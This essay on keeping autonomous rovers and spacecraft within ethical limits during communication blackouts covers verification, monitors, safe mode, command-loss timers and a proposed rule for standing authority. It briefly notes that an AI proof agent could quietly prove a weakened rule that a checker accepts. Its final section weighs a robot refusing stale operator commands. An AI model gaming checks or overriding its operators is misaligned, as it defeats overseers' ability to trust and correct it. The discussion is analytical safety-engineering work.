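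Farrell and colleagues tested the monitors by injecting one fault. They cut the gripper's force to 40 newtons, when the requirement was 180. The motor slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation. The monitors read log files after the run, so they could not have stopped the failure. A single fault is also little evidence of how many others they would catch.

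The team learned more from the monitors when nobody had injected anything. The robot met both requirements in simulation but broke them on the physical test bed. A safety mode in the arm shortened the pull to less than the required 0.3 m, and the gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, its maximum. The team changed the requirements to match, lowering the minimum pull to 0.2 m and accepting any force from 100 to 180 newtons.

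Changing the required force range was reasonable for a gripper, since the researchers chose the new range through experiments. Changing an ethical constraint this way would be dangerous. If a rover's brakes turned out to be too weak to keep it 25 m from a possible habitat, the engineers could make the monitor report success by changing 25 to 20. Whoever approved the original limit should have to approve the change.

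Simulation still finds many faults. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But those researchers already knew from the field test what to look for. Three of the debris requirements had neither a proof nor a monitor, including the requirement that the target be motionless before contact. The team met that requirement by keeping the target still, which isn't possible in orbit.

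### The error that came back on Deep Space 1

A proof about software covers only the software that was analysed. The classic case is NASA's Remote Agent, a program that could plan and carry out a spacecraft's activities by itself. It controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a short experiment in May 1999. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes what happened.

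In April and May 1997, their group at NASA Ames Research Center used the SPIN model checker on part of the program's executive, the component that carries out plans. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about another week and found five errors, which the developers acknowledged testing would probably have missed.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. Early the next day, it failed to order the ion engine to shut down, SpaceDaily reported. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped issuing commands. Two tasks within the software were each waiting for the other:

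1. One task checked whether a new event had arrived, and found none.
2. The event arrived just after the check.
3. The task went to sleep to wait for an event that had already happened.
4. The other task was waiting for a signal that only the sleeping task could send.

The error appeared only if the event arrived in the brief gap between the check and the sleep. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed it. The journalist John McHale quotes Muscettola, a member of the experiment team, as saying the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug.

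Two years earlier, in 1997, SPIN had found an error of exactly the same pattern in another part of the executive. After that analysis ended, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody model-checked it. After the failure, the Ames group asked for the source code without being told where the fault was. They received it on a Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and by Sunday had a model in which the checker found the deadlock. Recognising the pattern from 1997 helped them.

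The mission team had built in a single command that could switch Remote Agent off. After a six-hour rerun that Friday, the experiment had met all its objectives. The team wrote a patch but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the error was very unlikely to recur.

A proof that software obeys an ethical constraint covers only the version that was checked. Rovers receive new software for years after landing, so a team that verified its keep-out logic before launch would have to verify it again after every update that could affect it. The Ames group did not do this in 1997, partly because its job was to evaluate the method and it lacked the resources to check the whole program.

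### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to proving more has been the amount of human work it takes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, at about 20 person-years. AI is now quickly reducing that work. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), an AI agent proved 30.9% of a set of statements drawn from programs. Less than a year later, *RAIN* (2026) reported a success rate of over 90% on a software project published after the underlying language model, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the proofs. The two sets of problems differ, so the figures do not measure progress exactly.

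General-purpose tools can do this work too. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole statements to Claude Code, an ordinary programming agent, to prove in full. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), the same agent helped to verify more than 30 algorithms, including a notoriously intricate one for analysing networks. The proofs for the simulated Curiosity and the debris robot also used Dafny, so AI can probably do work of that kind already.

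None of these projects covers spacecraft flight software. The nearest may be AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), which concerns a US Air Force research platform for groups of cooperating drones. SPARK is a programming language designed for proof. AdaCore, which sells tools for it, says generative AI writes the related language Ada "quite well".

A separate program checks every step of an AI-written proof, so people don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to read the statement it proved. An agent that cannot prove "the rover never enters a listed zone" might instead prove "the rover never enters a listed zone while the monitor is on", and the checker would accept that too. The sensible precaution is to fix the wording of the rule before the agent starts and not let the agent edit it.

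Cheaper proofs would make it practical to verify a rover's constraints again after each update. They would not make the map any more accurate.

### Counting a detector's misses

A learned detector is harder to verify than hand-written rules. Engineers can prove some limited properties of neural networks, such as Luckcuck's example of whether two images that look identical to a person could receive different labels. But these proofs can't show that a detector recognises ground that might contain life, so engineers have to measure how often it is wrong.

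Suppose a detector misses 1 forbidden site in 1,000, and a rover meets 200 such sites during its mission. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time therefore has nearly a one in five chance of letting the rover onto protected ground at least once, unless something else stops it.

Showing that the detector is even that good takes thousands of trials. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. A team that runs 3,000 trials without a miss can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one miss occurs, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

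A stricter target requires many more trials. To keep the chance of any miss over 200 sites below 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and demonstrating that takes around 60,000 trials without a miss. The evidence applies only to the version of the detector that the team tested, because retraining it could introduce new mistakes.

The trials must also resemble the mission, which is especially difficult for Mars because nobody has a single confirmed picture of living Martian ground, let alone 3,000. A team could use pictures of desert crusts on Earth or computer-generated images, but it would then have measured the miss rate for those, and the arithmetic can't correct for how they differ from Mars.

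The assumption that misses are independent is also doubtful. If the detector fails on one kind of crust and the rover spends a month among such crusts, it may miss dozens in a row. The average could still be 0.2 misses per 200 sites, as in the first calculation, but most missions would have none and a few would have many, which could be worse for a habitat than an occasional isolated mistake.

A detector that labels all ground as forbidden never misses a forbidden area, but a rover that relied on it would never move. Any requirement for a low miss rate therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms.

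### Proving the wrong rule

Verification checks a system against a rule, while validation checks whether the rule is the right one. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal version, in which the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?"

In the debris study, for example, one requirement in English was that the software "shall generate several candidate grasping points", but the formal version required only that the number of points be at least zero. Every list meets that requirement, so software that never found a grasping point would satisfy it.

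The text of the aircraft study gives a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4, the worst, and damage to the unmanned aircraft itself rank 1, but the printed code for the brake-failure scenario reverses those ranks. The agent turned left as intended, so the listing probably contains an error or uses a different numbering convention. But an agent that applied the paper's definition to the printed ranks would drive straight into the manned aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had obeyed its policy. A similar error in a rover's policy could give protecting a weather station priority over protecting an astronaut.

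Engineers can use model checking to look for such mistakes. In the low-fuel scenario, the aircraft must choose a landing site, such as an empty field, a public road or a field with power lines. Dennis and Fisher describe checking every possible combination of sites to confirm, for instance, that the aircraft would land on a road only if no empty field was available. They compared the results with the behaviour they wanted, which tested the ranking as well as the code that applied it.

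The people who want a limit may not be able to read temporal logic. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified properties back into ordinary language so that these people can check them. A translation would help with the grasping points, since "at least zero" would look odd to them. It might not help with a rule that seems fine as worded but has bad effects, like the one that kept the lights off during a fire.

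For a rover, it would be better to show people the rule's effects as well. A model checker could list every kind of situation in which the software would make the rover enter protected ground, delay an astronaut or damage another team's equipment. Planetary protection officers, astronauts and other operators could then review the list and object to particular cases before launch. They could do this without understanding the code, but they would need the authority to send the rule back for revision.

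## What spacecraft do now when contact is lost

Once the radio link fails, nobody can upload a revised rule, and a spacecraft has only the instructions it already carries. Engineers have long planned for this by building in default behaviors, and any ethical constraint would have to work alongside them.

### Four kinds of silence

Engineers prepare differently for delayed contact, a short planned gap, a long blackout they can predict, and a loss nobody can explain.

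| Condition | Example | Duration | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed contact | Perseverance on a normal day | Minutes for each signal; a new plan every 1.7 Martian days on average | Carries out its plan and reschedules when something overruns |
| Planned gap | The orbiter MAVEN passing behind Mars | 20 to 30 minutes | Continues its normal work |
| Predictable blackout | Mars behind the Sun in November 2023 | 14 days without commands, including 2 without any signal | Works through stored commands; rovers stay parked |
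| Unexplained loss | MAVEN after 6 December 2025 | No limit; NASA ended the mission after six months | Protects itself and may try to restore contact |

Spacecraft traditionally cope with signal delay through measures such as timed command sequences, automatic retries of critical sequences, and fail-safe functions, according to Casasco. ESA has also studied longer periods of independence for EnVision, its planned Venus orbiter, which will dip repeatedly into the atmosphere to shrink its orbit. Casasco reports that onboard software could run this manoeuvre for 7 to 9 days, writing its own command sequences, but would have to keep the lowest point of the orbit within an altitude range set by people. Space Daily reports that the company ExLabs plans a mission to the asteroid Apophis in which the spacecraft would similarly decide on its own manoeuvres while operators handle oversight and planning.

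The spacecraft cannot at first distinguish between the four conditions, because in each one it receives no signal. It can distinguish a planned gap from a failure only by comparing the length of the silence with a time limit that people have stored on board.

### Two weeks behind the Sun

Solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, is the best-rehearsed of the long blackouts. NASA sent no commands to its Mars fleet from 11 to 25 November 2023 because hot gas from the Sun can corrupt radio signals, and a garbled command could cause "unexpected behaviors", according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*. NASA kept listening and expected health updates on all but the two days when Mars was fully behind the Sun's disc.

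The preparation takes months. Roy Gladden, the manager of NASA's Mars relay network, described the result as "to-do lists" for every spacecraft (Mars Daily's *NASA's Mars Missions Persist Through Solar Conjunction*). During an earlier conjunction, the orbiters kept observing and transmitting while the rovers took measurements without driving (NASA JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun*). The rover teams had chosen useful places to park beforehand. The spacecraft store most of their data until the blackout ends (NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*).

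Mars's latest solar conjunction peaked around 9 January 2026, and both rovers regained contact later that month. The Indian Panorama's *Mars is back from blackout* (2026) puts the interruption at two weeks, while Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026) puts it at about three. A robot's instructions therefore need to allow for some variation in a blackout's length, even when astronomers can predict the blackout years ahead.

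Perseverance normally chooses much of its own route, but its team doesn't let it drive during conjunction because they will be out of contact. The restriction is probably meant to protect the rover, since nobody could help it out of soft sand for two weeks.

### Stored commands, safe mode and the command-loss timer

A preloaded sequence is a list of commands with a time attached to each. The team writes, tests and uploads the list before the gap in contact, and the spacecraft's clock triggers each command at its set time. In the simplest version, nothing on board checks whether a command still makes sense before it runs. Perseverance's planner and executive add such checks.

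If something goes wrong during the sequence, the spacecraft may enter safe mode. Details vary, but the usual steps are these:

1. A monitor detects a fault, such as a low battery or an unexpected change of orientation.
2. The computer stops the planned sequence.
3. It switches off equipment that it can do without. TU Delft's *Command and Data Handling Lecture Notes* describe a computer that continuously checks the available power so that it can do this before vital systems fail.
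4. The spacecraft turns its solar panels towards the Sun and points an antenna to where it expects Earth to be.
5. It waits for people to diagnose the fault and send commands.

Safe mode responds to faults that the monitors can detect. *Command Errors* lists mistakes that this kind of protection cannot guard against, including wrong inputs to a manoeuvre and wrong timings for an observation. The computer can accept such commands as valid. A preloaded command to drill at the wrong coordinates would probably belong on the same list.

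The command-loss timer deals with silence itself, and *Command-loss timer*, an encyclopedia article, explains the logic:

1. Every command from Earth restarts the timer.
2. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a sign that the receiver has failed.
3. It then tries to restore communication, puts the spacecraft into a safe state, or does both. On some spacecraft it switches to a spare radio.

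Safe mode limits the decisions a spacecraft can make, but the timer allows it some new ones. After long enough without contact, the spacecraft may switch its own hardware without approval from the ground.

People have to choose the timer's length. A seven-day timer would run out halfway through a 14-day conjunction, and the spacecraft would start trying to fix a working radio. NASA had this problem with its two STEREO probes, which observe the Sun. Their timers restarted them after 72 hours without a command, but each was due to spend more than three months on the far side of the Sun. In October 2014, engineers tested the restart on STEREO-B. The timer worked, but the probe came back with a weak signal that soon vanished. Engineers regained contact nearly two years later, but only briefly.

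### What these functions assume

Above all, they assume that waiting is safe. It usually is for a rover parked on firm ground with enough power. But a lander halfway through its descent cannot wait, and a spacecraft whose solar panels face away from the Sun can wait only until its batteries run out.

These procedures are also designed for temporary losses of contact. Safe mode normally has no final step for when contact never resumes. The timer can keep switching the spacecraft to other radios, but it can't detect whether the ground station has broken down, the team has made a mistake or the mission has lost its funding.

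A less obvious assumption is that nothing outside the spacecraft needs attention in the meantime. Suppose a rover slides into a keep-out zone, and the tilt triggers safe mode. The rover has power and an antenna pointing at Earth, so it meets safe mode's requirements and stays where it is. If it runs on a nuclear power source, its waste heat will keep warming the ground it was supposed to avoid.

Protective functions can interfere with each other too. After working with NASA's Lunar Flashlight and another small satellite, McDonald and Lightsey recommend, in *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, a simpler set of spacecraft modes and explicit rules for how faults interact. Those rules would also have to cover any limit that protects a habitat, including whether it still applies when the battery is low.

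### Voyager 2 and MAVEN

A command-loss timer rescued NASA's Voyager 2 in April 1978, about eight months after launch, although it had also helped cause the problem. Controllers had sent the probe no command for a week, so the timer ran out and the computer switched to the backup receiver as if the main one had failed. The main receiver still worked, but the backup had a faulty part that prevented it from following normal changes in a signal's frequency. The computer later switched back to the main receiver, which worked for about half an hour and then failed permanently.

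Voyager 2 could no longer receive signals from Earth, so engineers could not command it to switch receivers. After another seven days without a command, its timer selected the backup again. By then engineers had worked out how to adjust their signal to the narrow band of frequencies the backup could pick up, and the probe went on to visit Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Both times the timer switched receivers, it did so because it was designed to treat silence as a sign of a broken receiver, which was correct only the second time.

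Engineers later stored a reduced programme of observations on board so that the probe could carry out part of its mission if the backup receiver failed too. After such a failure, nobody could have withdrawn those instructions.

MAVEN, an orbiter that studied the upper atmosphere of Mars, was working normally when it passed behind the planet on 6 December 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *NASA declares end to MAVEN Mars mission*. It should have reappeared 20 to 30 minutes later, but NASA's antennas detected no transmission.

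NASA recovered a fragment of data from recordings of radio signals, which showed that MAVEN was already in safe mode and spinning when it came out from behind Mars. *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy* gives the rate as about 2.7 turns a minute. The spacecraft was not designed to rotate in normal operation. NASA reported in June 2026 that the review board had concluded that the rotation drained the batteries, which cut power to the radio and left MAVEN beyond recovery. The board had not yet found the root cause and expected to deliver its final report later that year.

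MAVEN had entered safe mode, but that was not enough, because safe mode needs power, which depends on keeping the solar panels pointed at the Sun. Controllers sent commands to restart the computers. Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction* reports that they also searched the sky with the Curiosity rover's camera on two nights in December and found nothing. Solar conjunction then interrupted the search, which NASA resumed in January (NASA, 2026).

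Stahl (2026) reports in *NASA has lost a spacecraft around Mars. Is MAVEN gone for good?* that NASA had never accidentally lost track of a spacecraft orbiting another planet before MAVEN. MAVEN's orbit will eventually decay, and nobody can now choose where the wreck comes down. Any protection that relies on steering a spacecraft stops working when the spacecraft loses power.

Operators can also lose contact with spacecraft close to Earth, where signal delay hardly matters. In autumn 2026 the company Starfish Space lost contact with a servicing spacecraft in Earth orbit. Wall (2026) reports in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* that the company and its partners concluded they could not recover it.

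### A mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, intends its Autonomy-1 mission to do all its work after leaving the rocket "without a single command from the ground", in the company's words (Wall, 2026). AstroForge plans to operate many spacecraft at once, and controlling each by hand would be difficult and expensive.

Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, a Ukrainian translation of that article, describes the plan. A control system called Solo will coordinate the spacecraft's functions and operate a NASA instrument for studying the Sun's influence on space. Solo will run on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same outputs). Autonomy-1 will stay in Earth orbit and send down its measurements and a record of Solo's decisions, but AstroForge does not intend to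 send anything up.

Solo will first run in "shadow mode" on DeepSpace-2, a mission to a near-Earth asteroid. It will receive real data and make decisions, but the spacecraft won't carry them out. Engineers can then compare Solo's decisions with the operators'. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't show how Solo would handle the consequences of its own choices, because the spacecraft will follow only the operators' decisions.

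Neither step is far along. AstroForge finished assembling DeepSpace-2 by June 2026, about 15 months after losing its first deep-space craft, according to Aerospace America. AstroForge (2026) lists the launch for late 2026. Autonomy-1 is due to fly on Stoke Space's first orbital launch. In September 2026, Stoke was aiming for early 2027 (Dinner, 2026), but first launches often slip.

The limits AstroForge has described protect the spacecraft. In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, Gialich counts the software as successful if it keeps temperature and power within limits, copes with hardware failures and gives operators clear information. When power is very low, the spacecraft switches to a minimum-power mode. Futuro's account of Autonomy-1 mentions no action that Solo is forbidden to take. In Earth orbit, the most obvious action to forbid would be manoeuvring close to somebody else's satellite.

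The account also leaves unclear whether operators would be unable to send commands or would choose not to, in which case they could still intervene in an emergency. An ordinary command-loss timer would be no use on this mission because it would treat the planned silence as a fault. AstroForge would have to disable the timer, set it to outlast the mission, or give Solo some other way to detect that its receiver had failed.

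### Lost links in other fields

Drones and underwater vehicles lose contact far more often than spacecraft do, and the rules for them show more concern for bystanders.

Many small civil drones return to their take-off point or land when the control link fails. European Union rules require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain the link or, failing that, to end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. In the United States, operators of larger drones plan a lost-link route in advance so that air traffic controllers know where the aircraft will go. A new route chosen during the flight might save time, but other people could not plan around it.

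The mine-inspection drone in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* must also operate without satellite navigation. After a failure such as signal loss, it retraces its path and lands, because that path is the only part of the mine it has reason to consider passable. Its designers listed fire and explosion among the hazards, so the rule protects the mine and anyone in it as well as the drone.

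Underwater vehicles often work for hours without contact because radio hardly penetrates seawater. The same workshop report describes a vehicle that follows pipes or cables with limited communications, using separate functions for faults, battery charge and changes of plan. A common emergency response is to drop a weight, float to the surface and transmit a position. This mainly protects the vehicle and its data, and doesn't restrict what the vehicle decides before the emergency. It also fails when ice keeps the vehicle from surfacing. Britain's Autosub2 disappeared beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

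| Response to lost contact | Effect on new decisions | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft safe mode | Stops the mission's decisions; leaves those about power, pointing and radio | The spacecraft |
| Command-loss timer | Adds decisions about the spacecraft's own hardware | The spacecraft |
| Parking rovers during conjunction | Rules out driving | The rover |
| Civil drone's return or landing | Restricts flight to a predictable response | People and aircraft nearby, and the drone |
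| Mine drone's return | Restricts flight to the path already flown | People, the mine and the drone |
| Underwater vehicle's surfacing | Ends the mission; no limit before that | The vehicle and its data |

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule restricts one kind of decision because it could harm others, and lets the machine carry on with the rest. A similar rule for a rover might forbid drilling at any site that scientists had not approved before the link failed, but still let it drive, take pictures and keep itself warm.

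## Which constraints should hold, tighten or relax without contact

A robot that loses contact could stop until contact returns, continue under the last approval it received, or use wider discretion that people granted in advance. A rule that forbids unapproved drilling but still lets a rover drive and take pictures is a compromise between these three positions.

Constraints on Mars rovers already hold, tighten and relax at different times. Teams park the rovers during solar conjunction, but between ordinary contacts the rovers continue under the last approval. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) reports that by September 2023, Perseverance had driven as far as 699.9 m over three Martian days without human review. *Space AI* (2025) describes how Curiosity's software can select extra targets while the ground team is out of contact,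 following priorities that people uploaded. Engineers chose these arrangements to protect the rovers and collect more data, so they don't show whether an ethical constraint should hold, tighten or relax.

### The case for stopping

The argument for stopping has three premises:

1. During a blackout, no new approval can reach the robot.
2. Acting without approval is worse than waiting.
3. Stopping keeps every option open, so people can still choose between them later.

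The first premise is true by definition, but it doesn't rule out approval that people gave before the blackout. Whether the second holds depends on the action. An unapproved photograph of a hill harms nobody, while an unapproved hole in a habitat might do permanent damage. At Mars, a team that forbids every doubtful action during conjunction loses very little, because conjunction takes up less than 2% of a rover's time.

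Most of the argument's weight rests on the third premise, because a delay is harmless only if nothing gets worse in the meantime.

### Heat that continues after the wheels stop

The Curiosity and Perseverance rovers get their electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, and nobody can switch that heat off. Stopping a rover like these on icy ground might therefore cause contamination, because the heat could melt some of the ice and create a special region, where microbes from the rover could multiply.

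Specialists discussed this danger at a workshop in late 2017. *Report of the Joint Workshop on Induced Special Regions* (Meyer, Bakermans and colleagues) gives the consensus that a radioisotope generator on the surface would not create a special region. A buried one could, but it would pose no long-term threat to Mars, except possibly if it kept moving through an icy deposit. The slides of NASA's *Joint Workshop on Induced Special Regions* (2018), which do not represent agency policy, list what the participants still did not know, including how long the water would stay liquid and whether the ice would turn straight into vapour.

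*Can an Off-Nominal Landing by an MMRTG-Powered Spacecraft Induce a Special Region* (Shotwell, Hays and colleagues, 2019) models a crash on ground without ice. The parachute fails, and a heat-source module that gives off 250 watts hits loose soil at several hundred metres per second and buries itself 0.89 m deep. Its heat releases water bound in the surrounding minerals. The water moves outwards as vapour and freezes in cooler ground, and a thin layer of liquid forms inside the ice. For a limited time, some spots exceed the special-region limits for temperature and water activity. Temperatures settle after about a year, the water gradually escapes into the atmosphere, and the models show no way for microbes to reach a natural special region. Shotwell and colleagues conclude that such a crash would not count as "harmful" contamination under the Outer Space Treaty.

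The heat source is therefore a weaker counterexample than it appears. A parked rover seems safe, and a rover that has crashed hard enough to bury its generator can't follow any rule about stopping. Choosing the landing site carefully is more effective, and Curiosity's mission ruled out sites that might have had shallow ice. But the premise fails for a probe that melts its way down through ice, because the probe may keep sinking after its software has stopped everything else.

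### An orbit that keeps decaying

An orbiter in a low orbit can't safely stop and wait, because its orbit keeps decaying. COSPAR asks Mars orbiters to keep the chance of hitting the planet to at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and 5% in the following 30, unless they meet the spore limits for landers. An orbiter with fuel can climb to a safer orbit, but it may lose that option if it waits for instructions.

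Designers could require an orbiter to climb after a set time without a command, such as 60 days. MAVEN could not have done this, because it had run out of power by then. Climbing too early might also disrupt a working relay if the silence came from a fault on Earth. MAVEN relayed data from the rovers, and NASASpaceflight's *NASA loses contact with MAVEN, Perseverance continues roving around Jezero* (2025) reports that both rover teams had to adjust their plans without it.

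COSPAR's limits apply to failures as well as to normal flight, so a mission can't rely on the duty alone. Suppose an orbiter that failed in its low orbit would certainly fall between 20 and 50 years after launch. The mission could meet the 5% limit only if the chance of failing before the climb were no more than 5%. A team that couldn't show this would have to choose a higher orbit from the start or clean the spacecraft to the standard for landers.

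### An astronaut who needs help

A robot can close off options by standing still, most clearly when a person is in danger. If an astronaut is running out of air and the robot holds the spare tank, waiting means losing the chance to save the astronaut.

But a robot that has lost contact with Earth may still be able to get approval by radio from the astronaut or a colleague a few metres away. COSPAR recommends that one crew member have primary responsibility for the planetary protection provisions that affect the crew, and a mission could extend this role to the robots that work with the crew. "Without contact" would then mean that the robot could reach nobody with the authority to decide, on Earth or nearby. For that situation, its designers would still need to give it a duty to help and rank that duty against the limit on contamination before launch.

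Stopping is a sensible default for optional actions that could do lasting harm. It fails as a universal rule because heating, orbital motion and emergencies continue while the robot is stopped.

### A candidate rule

The following rule is this report's own construction, and no space agency or standards body has adopted it.

1. Prohibitions never relax because of a loss of contact.
2. Standing authority, which is permission given in advance for stated actions, has limits and an expiry date.
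3. A permission lapses early if the facts behind it become stale.
4. A short list of duties continues throughout.

In a form that software could check, an optional action a is allowed at time t only if

a is not forbidden, and t ≤ T(a), and age(f) ≤ L(f) for every fact f behind the permission.

T(a) is the expiry date for action a, and L(f) is the maximum age at which the robot may still rely on fact f. A fact also counts as stale once new evidence contradicts it. Duties need no current permission, but people must rank them against the prohibitions in advance.

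Each part extends something that already exists, in some cases a long way.

| Part of the rule | What it draws on | How far the source supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions never relax | COSPAR opposes relaxing guidelines for later crewed Mars missions without scientific review, justification and consensus | The text is about people revising a policy, but a robot without contact can't obtain any of the three |
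| Authority expires | Verma and colleagues report that no autonomous drive plan had lasted more than three Martian days without human review | The limit came from position error and had no moral purpose |
| Stale facts end permissions | COSPAR wants a mission to abandon its sample if new data put it in a stricter category and safe return is no longer certain | This applies only to bringing samples to Earth |
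| Duties continue | Dennis and Fisher used Asimov's laws, which forbid harm through inaction, to rank a robot's tasks | This was a demonstration, and the researchers acknowledge that the laws have obvious shortcomings |

The ban on relaxing prohibitions can keep a rover farther from a special region than necessary. The 2017 workshop agreed that the safe distance would shrink over time, because conditions on the Martian surface gradually sterilize whatever is exposed to them. A rover could calculate the shorter distance and move closer. But the workshop also warned that the inside of a spacecraft remains essentially unsterilized, so a cracked casing could invalidate the calculation. People can instead approve a schedule before the blackout, for instance 50 m in the first year and 30 m in the third. The prohibition would then change on a known date, whether or not the rover was in contact.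 People could also approve an exception for saving a life in advance.

When a permission expires should depend on the action it allows. A blackout can last longer than planned, so if all authority ended on day 14, a rover might sit idle for days needlessly. Permission to take photographs could last for months, while permission to drill could end after one hole. Even after a permission expires, the rover needs authority to end the action safely. Otherwise, a rover whose permission ran out halfway through drilling would have to leave the drill in the rock.

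### Less ground with every metre

Without instructions from Earth, Perseverance's software already tightens the limits on where the rover may drive. Verma and colleagues explain that as the rover drives and its position becomes less certain, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones, the areas planners marked as safe.

On one drive of 655.8 m over three Martian days, the uncertainty rose from zero to 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance. If a square keep-in zone 100 m wide lost that much from each side, it would shrink to about 34 m wide, and its area would fall from 10,000 square metres to about 1,170. A 60 m passage between two keep-out zones would close once the uncertainty reached 30 m, which at the same rate would happen after about 600 m of driving. *ShadowNav* (2024), which proposes locating a lunar rover in the dark by matching crater rims to a map, puts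 the drift of existing methods at about 2%. At that rate the passage would stay open for about 1,500 m.

Growing uncertainty about its position used to limit how long Perseverance could act alone, but since February 2026 the rover has been able to locate itself. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) says the calculation takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 cm. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it was right every time. JPL says the team can now command drives of "potentially unlimited distances" without contact. Position error therefore no longer limits how long the rover can drive alone, so people would have to choose any time limit.

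A new position fix also updates only one fact, the rover's location. It can't show that scientists have found another dark streak in pictures from orbit or that a second mission has landed nearby. The rover has to use the age of its information about such things to decide whether to rely on it. A map of possible wet slopes might be valid for one Martian season, and a list of other operators' positions for a week.

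### A possible sign of life on day two

Suppose a rover like ESA's Rosalind Franklin, which will carry a two-metre drill, enters a fourteen-day blackout with approval to drill three holes. On the second day, 1.5 m down in the first hole, its instruments detect a pattern of organic molecules that could come from living cells, ancient chemistry or contamination from Earth. Nobody can send the rover a command for another twelve days.

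Some scientists do consider that depth promising. *Energy-Limited Radiolytic Habitability in the Shallow Martian Subsurface* (2026) examines the idea that microbes could live there on chemical energy released when radiation breaks up molecules. Yet the rover's mission is not allowed to operate in a special region, according to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*. The drill and other parts that touch samples must be sterile, while the rest of the rover only has to meet the ordinary limits for landers.

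The drilling approval assumed that the site was not a special region, meaning one with a high potential for Martian life. A single reading doesn't show that this assumption was wrong, but it does cast doubt on the approval.

If the rover stops completely, it disturbs no new ground. But the drill stays in the hole for twelve days and could freeze in place, and a half-collected sample might dry out or warm up. Scientists could then be unable to examine the sample properly.

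If the rover continues under the last approval, it finishes the hole and delivers the sample to an instrument that breaks molecules apart by heating them. It then drives to the next site and drills again. By the time people can intervene, the rover may have used up the best part of the sample and carried material from the first site to the second on its drill, even though it followed every instruction.

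With wider discretion, the software might drill a second hole beside the first to see whether the signal repeats. Many scientists would want this, and if the source were a film of brine that soon evaporated, there might be no other chance. However, a second hole would bring a mostly unsterilized rover into further contact with ground that may be inhabited. The National Academies consider it essential that people can tell Earth organisms from Martian ones. If the signal came from contamination on the drill, it would appear in the second hole too and seem to confirm the first result.

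Under the candidate rule, the rover loses permission to drill deeper or start the other two holes once it gets the reading. It may still withdraw the drill, because its original permission included withdrawal. If the team has listed preserving evidence among the continuing duties, the rover also seals the sample and keeps it cold. It continues to take photographs and temperature readings. The rover then stays where it is and reports the find. A conjunction blocks reports for fewer days than it blocks commands, so a short alert might reach Earth before commands can be sent again, giving scientists more than a week to debate the first one.

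The rule could still make the team miss short-lived evidence. They could reduce that risk by approving one extra measurement in advance, using only the sterile parts. They would also have to decide how strong a signal should trigger the rule, since a rover that stopped drilling for every odd molecule would achieve little. But the mission should probably accept the rule's drawbacks, because a false alarm means a twelve-day delay, while nobody can undo a second hole.

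### When contact returns

People first need to know what the robot did. COSPAR suggests that missions document any deviations from their planetary protection requirements, and recommends that they report, within a year of the mission's end, which areas they may have contaminated. A state supervising a company's rover would need similar information. For each action under standing authority, the log should therefore record the permission the robot used, the age of the facts it relied on, and its position and uncertainty at the time. The log should also include the actions the software ruled out, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a limit was too strict. The robot should send possible violations first and routine entries later.

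The first command to arrive may itself be a problem. Suppose the alert about the organic molecules never got through, and on day 14 the operators send the command they had planned, to drill to two metres. Their information about the site is twelve days out of date and worse than what the robot has stored, so obeying could do permanent harm.

There is some precedent for ranking obedience below another duty. Dennis and Fisher describe a system based on Asimov's laws in which a robot obeys orders unless doing so conflicts with protecting a human. They used model checking to check every way of ranking two or three available tasks under the laws. The robot chose a task that broke the law about protecting itself only when every other task broke the law about obedience or the one about harm. This shows that software can apply such a ranking consistently, but not how a robot could tell whose information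 is out of date.

Sometimes the robot is mistaken. Before Perseverance could find its own position, it sometimes stopped because it had calculated that it might be near dangerous ground. Verma told JPL that people then had to tell it, "You're not lost, you're safe. Keep going." A rover that could refuse such a command might never move again. A faulty sensor could also strand it, because it would reject commands from the people trying to repair it.

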